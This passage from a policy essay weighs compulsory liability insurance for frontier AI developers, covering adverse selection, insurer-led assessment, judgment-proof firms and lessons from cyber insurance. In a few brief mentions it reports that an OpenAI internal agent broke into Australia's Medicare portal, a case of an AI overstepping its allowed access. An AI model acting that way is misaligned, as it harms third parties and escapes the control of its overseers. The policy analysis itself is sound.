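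*Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2010) reviewed tests of this kind and found mixed results. The link appears in some markets, and among some groups of buyers within a market, but not in others. Cohen's earlier study of Israeli car insurance found it among drivers with at least three years' experience but not among beginners, possibly because beginners don't yet know how well they drive. If so, a developer's information advantage over its insurer should be smallest when a model is new to everyone and grow as the developer tests and runs it.

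A link between cover and claims can also come from moral hazard, and the absence of a link doesn't prove that buyers have no private information. Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, found that Americans knew things about their own risk of needing long-term care that insurers had not used. Yet those who bought long-term care insurance were no more likely to enter a nursing home than those who didn't. Some bought it because they expected to need care, while others bought it because they were cautious, and cautious people needed less care. Economists call this second pattern advantageous selection.

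Advantageous selection is plausible for AI companies. A board that worries about accidents might buy more insurance and also pay for more testing, while a reckless founder might do neither. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in the frontier AI industry, which is young and has many venture-backed start-ups.

Suppose the riskiest developer in the example wrongly believes that its expected loss is $10 million and will pay at most $12.5 million for cover, while the safest developer is cautious and will pay up to $25 million. At a price of $20 million, the safest and middle developers buy cover, the riskiest goes without, and the insurer breaks even. A mandate would now bring in the riskiest developer instead of the safest one, and the price for the other two would double to $40 million.

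Nobody can yet test which pattern holds for frontier developers, because there are too few of them, their contracts are mostly confidential, and large claims are rare. The three developers in the example would together have a claim about once every eight years, and the riskiest would have a 43% chance of going ten years without one. Even an insurer with a decade of records could easily mistake the riskiest developer for the safest.

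### Ignorance that both sides share

Much of what an insurer would like to know about frontier AI is unknown to the developer too. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls information asymmetry the most fundamental barrier to insuring AI. Its main concern is that insurers can't see which models their business customers use or whether those customers have safety controls. But it lists the lack of data on how often AI losses occur as a separate failure, and disclosure by customers wouldn't fill that gap. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the developer may not have a good estimate either.

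The market wouldn't unravel if the developers knew as little about their own risks as the insurer does. If each of the three knew only the average, each would expect to lose $40 million and would pay up to $50 million for cover, so all three would buy at $40 million. The premium would be just as uninformative as under the mandate, but a duty to disclose would not improve it, because the developers would have nothing to disclose. Some buyers might still drop out, because a real insurer would probably add a margin for the uncertainty or keep its limits low.

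Problems start when a developer investigates its own risk. If the safest developer learns that its expected loss is only $10 million, it will want a lower price or will leave. If the riskiest learns that its expected loss is $80 million, it will want to keep its policy at $40 million and say nothing. If it has to share its findings and pay more because of them, it might prefer not to investigate. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched an enormous number of old runs. A developer whose premium rose with each incident it found would have a financial reason to search less carefully, at least until an incident led to a claim. A single compulsory price doesn't create that reason, but it doesn't reward the developer for searching either.

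## The case for compulsory insurance

In several current proposals, a frontier AI developer would pay an auditor to judge how dangerous the developer is. Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston who advises legislators on AI, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that an insurer should do this instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money.

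Trout also supports a mandate, though for partly different reasons. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would probably gain from such a law. He says he completed his research before joining the company and that it did not fund the work.

### Insurers instead of paid auditors

Some American lawmakers want governments to license private organisations that would check developers' safety work. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire one. Connecticut has passed a law that lets a state department approve up to five in a pilot. A certificate from one of these organisations would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. The organisations would compete for business, and developers would typically choose and pay them.

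Weil expects this competition to make the checks too lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms that issued securities could shop around among credit-rating agencies, and an agency that graded strictly risked losing the work. A government could take away a lenient auditor's licence, but it would need experts who could check the auditor's technical judgments. If it had those experts, he argues, it would have much less reason to rely on private auditors.

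An insurer that charges too little pays out more in claims than it collects, and one that charges too much loses the developer to a competitor. The insurer also stays exposed to losses until the policy ends, so it has a reason to keep checking the risk. It could hire the same specialists an auditor would hire, or pay an outside firm to test the models. That firm would answer to a client that loses money if the tests are wrong.

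Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation whose mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down, and electricity was a new fire risk. Car insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

Both organisations could buy products such as lamps or cars and test them until they broke, but no insurer or other outsider can test an unreleased frontier AI model without the developer's permission. Weil argues that insurers should charge more wherever they can't assess the risk, so that developers can lower their premiums by letting insurers see more. The safest developer in the previous section's example would save $30 million a year if it could prove that its expected loss was $10 million rather than the average of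 $40 million.

Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover, which could vary with the circumstances, and would check that insurers were solvent. It would not have to decide which models were safe. Each policy would cover all of a developer's operations for a year. Insurers would base the premium on the computing power used in training, the results of safety and capability tests, and how widely the developer deploys its models. They would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computers. Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. This would help outsiders a good deal, since they can't tell from a premium alone why the insurer chose it.

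Weil doesn't claim that premiums would reflect every risk. An insurer can't lose more than it has, so it gains little from estimating the chance of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it several times over. Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake in such extreme risks than a paid auditor, and he wants targeted public oversight of them as well. His claim that a price is a better guide to risk than an audit therefore applies only to losses that private capital could cover.

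### A developer that cannot pay for all the harm

The other main argument for compulsion is that some developers are judgment-proof. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $50 million a year to $25 million, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its own expected loss would only fall from $10 million a year to $5 million, which is too small a saving to justify spending $20 million.

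| Developer's cover | What the precaution saves the developer each year | Does it pay $20 million for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | No |
| Full cover, premium based on its own risk | $25 million | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | No |

With full cover and a risk-based premium, the developer pays $50 million a year without the precaution and $25 million with it (if the insurer has no expenses and makes no profit), so it has the same reason to buy the precaution as society does. Full cover at a flat premium is worse than no insurance, because the developer pays the same amount whether or not it takes care. It wouldn't buy even a precaution that halved the risk for $3 million, which an uninsured developer would buy.

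The developer wouldn't choose to be insured, even at a fair price. Without insurance, the risk costs it an average of $10 million a year. With insurance and the precaution, it would spend $45 million. Supporters of a mandate think the law has to require cover because the extra $35 million is mostly harm that the developer was leaving its victims to bear.

The example assumes a policy with a limit of $50 billion, and nobody sells one. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. If the developer had a $20 billion policy that paid before its own money did, the precaution would save it $10 million in premiums and $5 million of its own expected loss. That total of $15 million is less than the precaution's $20 million cost. The precaution would be worthwhile only if the developer and its insurer together had at least $40 billion at stake. With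 the $300 million of cover reported for OpenAI in 2025, the precaution would cut the premium by only $150,000.

The policy could instead pay only after the developer had used up its own assets, which Trout says Weil prefers. With $40 billion of cover on top of its own $10 billion, the developer would save $5 million by taking the precaution even if the premium were flat. Badly priced insurance would then be no worse than none. But the insurer would lose nothing in accidents below $10 billion, so it would have little reason to help prevent them.

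A third way to limit the damage from a flat premium is to make the developer pay a share of each loss. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an unsigned policy memo, suggests a share of perhaps 10% to 20%. In the example, the precaution would be worth $2.5 million to the developer at a 10% share and $5 million at a 20% share. Even the higher share only restores the incentive the developer had when uninsured. The precaution would be worth the full $25 million to the developer only if the insurer noticed it and lowered the premium.

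Some premiums could reduce harm even if insurers couldn't measure how careful a developer is. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that insurers can base prices on a company's size and how widely it deploys its systems. A developer that doubled its deployment would pay more, so it might expand more slowly. But a careful developer and a reckless one with the same size and deployment would pay the same premium.

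### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance creates moral hazard, so it can reduce harm only if insurers do something that more than offsets that hazard. Trout argues that they can when companies already had poor incentives before buying insurance. He then asks whether these insurers would make the effort.

He finds several causes of poor incentives in frontier AI besides judgment-proofness. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and research on rare disasters doesn't help them win customers. A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit. One company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did to American nuclear power, yet each company would like the others to pay to prevent it. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and some developers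 may expect the government to rescue them.

An insurer can sometimes correct these problems because its incentives differ from a developer's. If it covers several developers, research that makes them all safer reduces the claims it receives from each. It also has no stake in which developer wins the race. Fire insurers were in a similar position. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbouring houses, so an insurer that covers the whole street gets more of the benefit than the homeowner does.

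Trout expects insurers to do less to improve safety when the victims are customers. People stop buying a product that keeps hurting them, so the seller already has a reason to fix it. He thinks insurers could help most with catastrophes that harm bystanders, and he counts an accident as a catastrophe if it causes at least about $100 million in damage. This appears to conflict with Weil's view that insurers are poor judges of the most extreme risks, partly because the two use different thresholds. Most accidents that cause between $100 million and $20 billion in damage would count as catastrophes for Trout and as insurable losses for Weil.

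Whether insurers realise this potential depends partly on the size of the policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He also finds that insurers do more when they specialise in one industry, and that mutuals have the best record. Clear liability rules help too, because if a company can escape liability by hiding evidence of its negligence, it may be cheaper for its insurer to hire good lawyers than good safety engineers.

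Trout's favourite example is nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers operators' liability, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 years of reactor operation. According to Trout, this proved to be roughly the right order of magnitude, while the latest government report at the time had estimated once every 20,000 years. This is a small test because serious incidents are so rare, but it shows that insurers can sometimes make reasonable estimates without much data.

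However, the pool already covered Three Mile Island when the accident happened. Afterwards, the operators created a body to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The mutual now requires its members to belong to that body and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better than ordinary insurers, but the mutual's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the accident, which frightened the whole industry, and of federal regulators, who can revoke a plant's licence.

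### Trout's two designs for a mandate

These findings lead Trout to reject one kind of compulsory insurance and favour another.

| Feature | Broad, shallow and permissive (rejected) | Narrow, deep and restrictive (favoured) |
|---|---|---|
| Losses covered | Routine and catastrophic | Catastrophic only |
| Limits | Low | High |
| Who may provide the cover | Any insurer, including the developer's own captive | A specialised insurer or mutual, but no pure captives |

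The broad design resembles compulsory car insurance and might be easier to pass into law. But developers can already buy some cover for routine accidents, and their customers already push them to prevent those accidents. Insurance with low limits would therefore add moral hazard for routine accidents, where insurers have least to offer, and would give insurers little reason to study catastrophes. It might also add little protection for victims, because a large developer can pay for small accidents itself.

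If the law accepted pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their owners, the richest developers would probably use them, as Trout says Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. A developer could then comply without any outsider assessing its models. Trout objects that captives aren't independent enough to restrain their owners and can't solve problems that developers share, such as the industry's reputation.

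Trout's preferred insurer is a mutual owned by the developers. Each developer would pay premiums based on its risk and activity and help choose the board. If one developer caused a disaster, the others would help pay for it, so they would have a reason to police one another. If the developers refused to form a mutual, the government could require cover and make insurers provide it through a joint company. Trout expects this arrangement to cost developers more and make their relations with the insurer more hostile.

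This design gives up the part of Weil's argument that relies on customers being able to leave an insurer that overcharges. Trout would like a single specialist insurer to cover all the major developers. If cover is compulsory, a developer that thinks its premium is too high would have nowhere else to go. A mutual softens this problem because its surplus belongs to its policyholders, but it also means the developers would jointly own the organisation that assesses them. They might be reluctant to show their test results to a board chosen by their competitors, and they might agree not to look too closely at risks they all take.

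Trout's comparison also depends on high coverage limits, and he doesn't think commercial insurers can offer more than about $20 billion. A mutual that began with a few billion dollars would take years to collect that much from premiums, unless its members put in a large sum at the start.

### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets

A government could also deal with judgment-proof companies by requiring them to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005) compared this approach with compulsory insurance in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem*.

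A minimum asset requirement works even if nobody can observe how careful a company is. If the developer in the example had to hold $50 billion, the precaution would save it $25 million a year, so the developer would buy it. No insurer would have to look at its test results. But the requirement shuts companies with fewer assets out of the industry, including those whose work would be worth more than the harm they might cause.

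Compulsory insurance lets these companies take part, because they only have to pay the premium. It also gives them the right incentive to take care, but only if the insurer can see how careful they are and charges accordingly. Shavell's comparison therefore depends, like the table above, on whether the premium falls when the developer takes a precaution. His analysis supports a mandate less for frontier AI, where developers hold so much private safety information, than it would for an industry that insurers could easily inspect.

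The answer may be different for precautions that make an accident smaller instead of less likely. Suppose a containment system would reduce the harm from $50 billion to $30 billion without changing the 0.1% chance of an accident. A developer with $30 billion would lose everything in either case, so it would gain nothing financially from the system. An insurer that covered the full $50 billion and could see the system would cut the premium by $20 million, which is 0.1% of the $20 billion reduction in harm. Trout cites Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals When Harm Is Endogenous* (2019) for the view that insurance may do better in such cases. Many AI safeguards limit harm in this way, such as systems that detect a misbehaving agent and shut it down before it does more damage.

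Trout points out that a higher asset requirement also brings more companies close to failure if they have to stop operating when their assets fall below it. Companies in financial trouble tend to spend less on safety, because they worry more about next month's bills than about a rare accident.

### Oil wells, fuel tanks and factory pollution

The best evidence about these policies comes from polluting industries. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied oil and gas producers in Texas. Small producers could go bankrupt and leave the public to pay for cleaning up their leaking or unplugged wells. In the early 2000s, Texas began enforcing a rule that every operator post a bond or equivalent security, from $25,000 for an operator with a few wells to $250,000 for one with a hundred or more.

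Roughly one producer in twenty left the market when the rule took effect. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. The remaining small producers cut their output a little, and larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Pollution problems fell substantially. These results are strong evidence that judgment-proof companies take too little care and that a financial requirement can change their behaviour.

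Clean-up bonds are weaker evidence about insurance in particular, because a bonding company that pays for a clean-up can usually demand the money back from the operator. The operator therefore still has a reason to prevent accidents, and the bonding company doesn't have to overcome the moral hazard that a liability insurer would. The amounts were also tiny compared with the possible harm from frontier AI.

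Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) test pricing more directly in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*. American petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, and federal rules require the owners to show that they can pay to clean up leaks. Many states set up public funds that met this requirement for the owners and charged them regardless of risk. Michigan ended its fund in the mid-1990s, so owners there had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak.

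The researchers compared leaks over 14 years and found that the change to private insurance reduced them by more than 20%. They estimated that it prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years. Owners were insured before and after the change, so the study comes close to comparing the flat premium in the example with the risk-based one.

Fuel tanks are much easier to insure than frontier AI. An insurer can find out how old a tank is, what it is made of, and whether it has leak detectors. Thousands of past leaks show how much each of these matters. Michigan's experience suggests that risk-based premiums work when insurers can measure risk, but it doesn't show whether insurers could measure the risk of a new AI model.

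Studies of China's pollution liability insurance are less encouraging. *New Evidence of Moral Hazard* (Chen et al., 2022) found signs that insured companies took less care of the environment. *The Impact of Insurance on Pollution Emissions* (Shi et al., 2023) found somewhat better results, but Trout describes the benefit in such studies as weak at best.

Trout thinks the type of pollution explains the difference. The Chinese results concern frequent, less severe pollution, while insurance seems to have done better with oil spills and leaking storage tanks. This supports his preference for a mandate limited to catastrophes. But the studies also differ in country, courts, insurers and how premiums were set, and so few studies can't show which difference mattered. A fuel leak at one petrol station is far below Trout's $100 million threshold for a catastrophe. The Chinese and American results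 might just as easily differ because Michigan's insurers priced risk more accurately.

### Costs and smaller developers

Critics worry that compulsory cover would be too expensive. Weil replies that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford premiums in proportion to its risks. If a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, he thinks the system is working as it should.

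The reply is persuasive if the premium mostly reflects expected harm, but a real premium for a rare catastrophe would include much more. An insurer that promises to pay $50 billion must have the money available, and investors want a return on it. In a rough calculation, Trout assumes that American property and liability insurers charge an average of 2% to 3% of the cover they provide. At 2%, a $50 billion policy would cost $1 billion a year, which is twenty times the expected loss in the example. The true rate could be quite different, since most of that average comes from more common risks.

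Anthropic could pay a $1 billion premium without much trouble, but the developer in the example would have to spend a tenth of its assets on it every year. If the precaution reduced only the part of the premium that covers expected claims, it would save just $25 million of that $1 billion.

More lawsuits could add to the cost. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* warns that injured people and their lawyers are more likely to sue a company when they know an insurer can pay. Some of the additional claims would be weak, but others would be good claims that nobody would have brought against a bankrupt company, and paying those is one of the purposes of the mandate.

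High premiums would be harder on new companies than on established ones. If insurers charge extra when they can't assess a risk, a start-up with no record will pay more than an equally safe large company. Texas gained when small producers left because many of them were among the worst polluters, but nobody knows whether small AI developers are more dangerous than large ones.

Insurance can also help smaller companies compete. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (2024) that it lets firms too small to insure themselves take on uncertain AI investments. (Several of the co-authors work for the Japanese insurance group Aioi.) Compulsory insurance is much easier on newcomers than a rule that every developer must own $50 billion. A ban on captives would help too, since otherwise the largest companies could insure themselves cheaply while their smaller rivals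 had to pay the market price.

A government could reduce the burden further by requiring less cover from developers whose models can do less damage. It would have to be careful about using company size as the test, because a small developer that publishes a highly capable model could cause as much harm as a large one. Small developers are also more likely to be judgment-proof, so exempting them would remove the mandate where the basic argument for it is strongest.

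### Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof

In mid-2025, Trout assessed which AI companies could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion, the most he thought insurers could cover. He was confident that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. He thought the bill would probably bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise more money from investors.

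By September 2026, a $20 billion bill would have taken only about 15% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. The company has more than the $40 billion a developer would need for the precaution in the example to be worth buying. Bankruptcy would also cost its shareholders the future profits that gave it a value of about $2 trillion when its shares began trading. The classic argument for compulsory insurance therefore still applies to smaller developers, but it hardly applies to Anthropic for any loss that an insurer could cover. Commercial insurers wouldn't have the money to cover a loss large enough to bankrupt Anthropic.

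Trout had already concluded, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness was not the main reason to require insurance. He puts more weight on competition, overconfidence and the other problems described above. Of these, an accurate premium could most directly correct overconfidence. Suppose a developer could pay the full $50 billion, but its founder believes the yearly chance of disaster is 0.01% when it is really 0.1%. The founder thinks the precaution saves $2.5 million a year and doesn't buy it. An insurer that knew the true chance would offer to cut the premium by $25 million a year in return for the precaution, and the founder could accept without agreeing about the risk.

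This argument for compulsory insurance only works if the insurer estimates the risk better than the founder, even though the founder can see all of the company's test results. That is possible, since people can have good information and still judge it badly. Insurers have more practice assessing rare disasters, and they have no product launch at stake.

An accurate premium would do much less about the race between developers. Trout acknowledges that if insurers only charged a fair price, a developer would face the same choice between safety and speed as before. A company that expects to win a market worth trillions by launching six months early won't delay its launch to save $25 million. To change that decision, the insurer would have to require certain safeguards before launch and refuse coverage without them. Under a mandate, that refusal would stop the developer from operating legally,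 which would give the insurer much of the power of a licensing authority.

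## The case for public rules instead of insurers

For about ten years, American officials hoped that cyber insurers would push companies to protect their computers better. Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that this didn't happen and that AI insurance would fail for similar reasons.

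In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026), who teaches law at Yale, is more worried about liability itself. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from finding out how dangerous their systems are. That would be a problem even if no developer had insurance. All three professors want governments to make developers test their systems and report problems before a disaster, rather than only pay for the harm afterwards.

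### Twenty years of cyber insurance

In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Victims who learned about a breach could sue, so insurers began to cover the legal costs. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute found that a breached company spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, compared with $170,000 on notifying people.

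In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable in Washington on how to expand this market. Officials expected more insurance to bring better security. Insurers could use past claims to work out which protections stopped attacks, then give discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also change their requirements at each yearly renewal, while a government might take years to pass one regulation.

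At least four million American firms had cyber insurance by 2020, twice as many as four years earlier, according to *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023). But insurers struggled to find out how well their customers protected themselves. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, which can miss important details. A company might truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even though it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry, as Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

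Insurers also lacked good data on attacks. The law made companies report stolen personal data, but they could keep most other incidents secret. Even the claims that insurers paid were a poor guide to the future because attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, insurers received far more claims than they expected for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Many customers' premiums then doubled or tripled, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) quotes an underwriter who said the insurer had rebuilt its ransomware model from the underwriter's own understanding, "not from real data".

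Politicians became more active after a ransomware attack shut down a major American fuel pipeline. In 2022, President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the federal government. In October 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff expected the requirement to take effect only in 2026.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* sees this history more favourably, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that some insurers demanded it, but say that insurers had trouble checking whether customers used it properly. Their two articles rely on the market's history and don't compare similar companies with and without insurance. The Michigan study of fuel tanks compared leaks before and after a change in pricing, so it is better evidence about what premiums can do,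 though the cyber record is more useful for judging whether insurers will try to set such premiums when the risk is hard to measure.

### Why competing insurers don't inspect

Suppose two companies in the same industry have the same revenue. The careful one has expected cyber claims of $10,000 a year and the careless one $30,000. An insurer with no expenses could charge each $20,000. A thorough inspection of either company's network would cost $25,000. The careful company would save at most $10,000 by proving it was careful, so the inspection isn't worth its cost.

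An insurer with thousands of customers can pay its claims without learning which ones are careful. But if it charges them all the same premium, careless companies have little reason to improve. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore think a pricing method can keep insurers solvent while doing almost nothing for safety. An insurer that inspected its customers closely would also risk losing them, because they and their brokers prefer quick checks.

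Schwarcz had already made a broader version of this argument with fellow insurance scholar Kenneth Abraham in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout cites their article for cases in which insurers charged too little to win market share, failed to coordinate, or helped customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Failing to coordinate is a particular problem for research. An insurer could spend $10 million finding out which security tools work, but once it listed those tools in its requirements, its competitors could copy the list for free.

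Trout says everyone agrees that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but people disagree about how often and under what conditions. Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers are especially important after a loss, when a company has less reason to limit damage that its insurer is paying for. According to Woods and colleagues, research on cyber insurance is also more positive about insurers' help after an attack than about their effect on prevention. Such help could be useful when an AI agent places thousands of unwanted orders, but it would do much less after a catastrophe that killed people before anyone could contact the insurer.

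Revenue would probably be an even worse measure of risk for a frontier developer than for an ordinary company. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal system, so it had no paying users. A developer could also double its revenue by raising its prices, without making its models any more dangerous.

Schwarcz and Wolff don't think insurers will fail with every kind of AI. In an interview in *Managing AI Risks*, Wolff (2026) said insurers could do well with self-driving cars. Car accidents are common, insurers hear about almost all of them, and it is easy to tell when a computer was driving. Insurers could learn which software fails at night or on badly marked roads and require fixes. By contrast, a company hit by malware may never learn whether the attacker used AI to write it.

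### How legal privilege kept incident reports from insurers

American insurers that pay claims for a cyberattack often don't find out what went wrong, because two rules keep lawyers' work confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects conversations between lawyers and their clients about legal advice, and it can extend to experts the lawyers hire. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers and their experts prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A company that forgot to update its software has good reason to want this protection, since victims could use a report about the mistake against it in court.

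After an attack, the customer calls the insurer's hotline, where a law firm usually answers. The lawyers often hire the technical investigators themselves, so that a court is more likely to treat the findings as confidential. Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, and found that most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from producing formal reports or writing down recommended fixes. When investigators did write a report, some lawyers asked for changes that obscured the cause of the attack.

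Showing the report to an insurer might end its legal protection, so lawyers generally answer insurers' questions by phone instead. Schwarcz and colleagues, who interviewed more than sixty people, found that insurers "virtually never" receive written findings from the investigators. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them keep copies or take photos. (The two studies have three researchers in common and seem to share many interviews, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.)

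Insurers accepted this partly because they also pay for the lawsuits. If victims obtained a damaging report, the insurer might have to fund a larger settlement. Some insurers also feared losing customers, and others didn't know how to use a technical report. The lawyers also worried that an insurer might use the report to reject the claim or raise the premium. As a result, insurers often couldn't tell which protections had been in place when an attack succeeded, or learn which ones to demand from other customers.

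Frontier developers would have at least as much reason for secrecy, since an AI accident could lead to much larger lawsuits. But an insurer with more money at stake would have more reason to insist on seeing reports. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that insurers asked for reports on claims worth millions but not on smaller ones. Another described a foreign insurer that got the report by refusing to pay without it.

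A contract can establish in advance that investigators' findings will be shared, as happens in the credit card industry. Businesses that accept cards must agree that, after a breach of card data, a certified investigator will examine what happened and share the findings with the industry's standards council. The drawback is that people suing the company may also get to see those findings. When customers sued the retailer Target over its 2013 breach, Target accepted that they could see the card industry's investigation, but it kept a separate investigation by its own lawyers confidential.

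An AI insurer could write a similar duty into its policies, but developers' lawyers would probably respond by putting less in writing. JD Supra's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident* warns that findings shared with insurers can lose legal protection, and that courts have increasingly ordered companies to hand over outside investigators' reports.

Public agencies had mixed success too. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission because his clients needed to stay on good terms with it. Many lawyers thought it wasn't worth cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission. A state insurance regulator usually got what it asked for when an insurer suffered a breach, because it could threaten to revoke the insurer's licence. A public reporting rule for AI would therefore need a penalty that developers take seriously. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest giving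 companies stronger confidentiality for their investigations and, in return, requiring them to publish specific facts about each attack. Companies could then write honest reports, and outsiders would still learn enough to hold them responsible.

### Whether lawsuits discourage developers from looking

Ramakrishnan broadly supports suing frontier developers for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. But he thinks liability can make developers less willing to investigate new risks and share what they find. This would be especially harmful in frontier AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks.

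Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. An investigation would cost $1 million and lead to a partial fix that halves the chance of an accident. If one happened anyway, the victims' lawyers could show the jury that the developer knew about the danger when it released the model, which would raise the victims' chance of winning from 30% to 80%.

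| | The developer doesn't investigate | The developer investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $5 million |
| Victims' chance of winning if it happens | 30% | 80% |
| Expected damages | $3 million | $4 million |
| Cost of the investigation | Nothing | $1 million |
| Total expected cost to the developer | $3 million | $5 million |

The investigation would prevent $5 million of expected harm for $1 million, but it would leave the developer $2 million worse off. (These numbers are only an illustration, and they count only damages and the cost of the investigation.)

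A well-informed insurer wouldn't fix this problem. Insurers pay for legal damages rather than harm, so in this example the insurer would expect to pay $3 million if the developer did not investigate and $4 million if it did. It would therefore charge the safer developer more, whereas supporters of compulsory cover usually assume that better information will lead to lower premiums for safer developers.

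Changing the liability rules could help. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let victims put their case to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something much like a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. If this gave victims an 80% chance of winning whether or not the developer had investigated, the developer's expected damages without the investigation would rise to $8 million. Paying $1 million for an investigation that reduced them to $4 million would then make sense. Trout also finds that insurance works best with no-fault liability, where victims don't have to prove carelessness. Under that rule, investigating would lower expected damages in the example from $10 million to $5 million, so an informed insurer would reward it.

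Ramakrishnan doesn't think any change to liability rules can solve the problem completely, partly because victims can't sue until they know what harmed them. Services Australia learned about the break-in at its Medicare portal from OpenAI, nearly three months after it happened. A developer that expects nobody to trace an accident back to it can save money by staying silent, even if the law would make it pay for every accident that victims could prove.

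Developers also have reasons to investigate. A jury might blame a developer for skipping a test that most of its competitors run, which would make ignorance less useful as a defence. The threat of blame would be weaker for the new and poorly understood dangers that concern Ramakrishnan than for familiar ones, because there may be no standard test for them. Developers also want to know whether their products work and to keep their customers' trust. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own old runs, although the search could only have increased its exposure to lawsuits.

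Ramakrishnan's claim about frontier developers is a prediction based on their incentives. The interviews about cyberattacks support it by analogy. Although most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, the interviews show that even this modest risk of litigation can change what companies write down. But a company hit by ransomware has to investigate enough to get its computers working again, while a developer whose model hasn't yet hurt anyone can decide not to investigate. The interviews are therefore better evidence that liability discourages disclosure than that it discourages investigation.

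Ramakrishnan wants a government institution or credibly neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate risks properly. An authority with that power could order the $1 million investigation even if the developer preferred to avoid it. But the authority would still have to know which investigations to order, and developers might know more about that than it did.

### Insurers' record with four hard-to-price risks

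Trout answers doubts about pricing mainly with four case studies, on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He finds that insurers price uncertain risks fairly well when they recognise them, and badly when they don't. Before September 11, 2001, for example, American commercial policies generally covered terrorism without charging separately for it.

By this standard, insurers should do better with AI than they did a few years ago. Their ordinary policies used to cover it without mentioning it, but the new exclusions show that many insurers now recognise the risk. A compulsory policy written for frontier developers would make the risk even harder to overlook. Trout notes in a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff for the Institute for Law & AI that several start-ups, including his employer, are competing to help insurers price AI risks.

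An insurer that recognises a risk may refuse to cover it rather than price it. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. CSIS describes insurers as regulating by withdrawal.

An insurer can also recognise a general danger without foreseeing the form it will take. Cyber insurers knew in 2019 that they were covering criminal attacks, but the rise in ransomware claims still surprised them. An AI insurer might set a sensible price for covering defamation by chatbots and then face claims from a kind of accident that nobody had considered.

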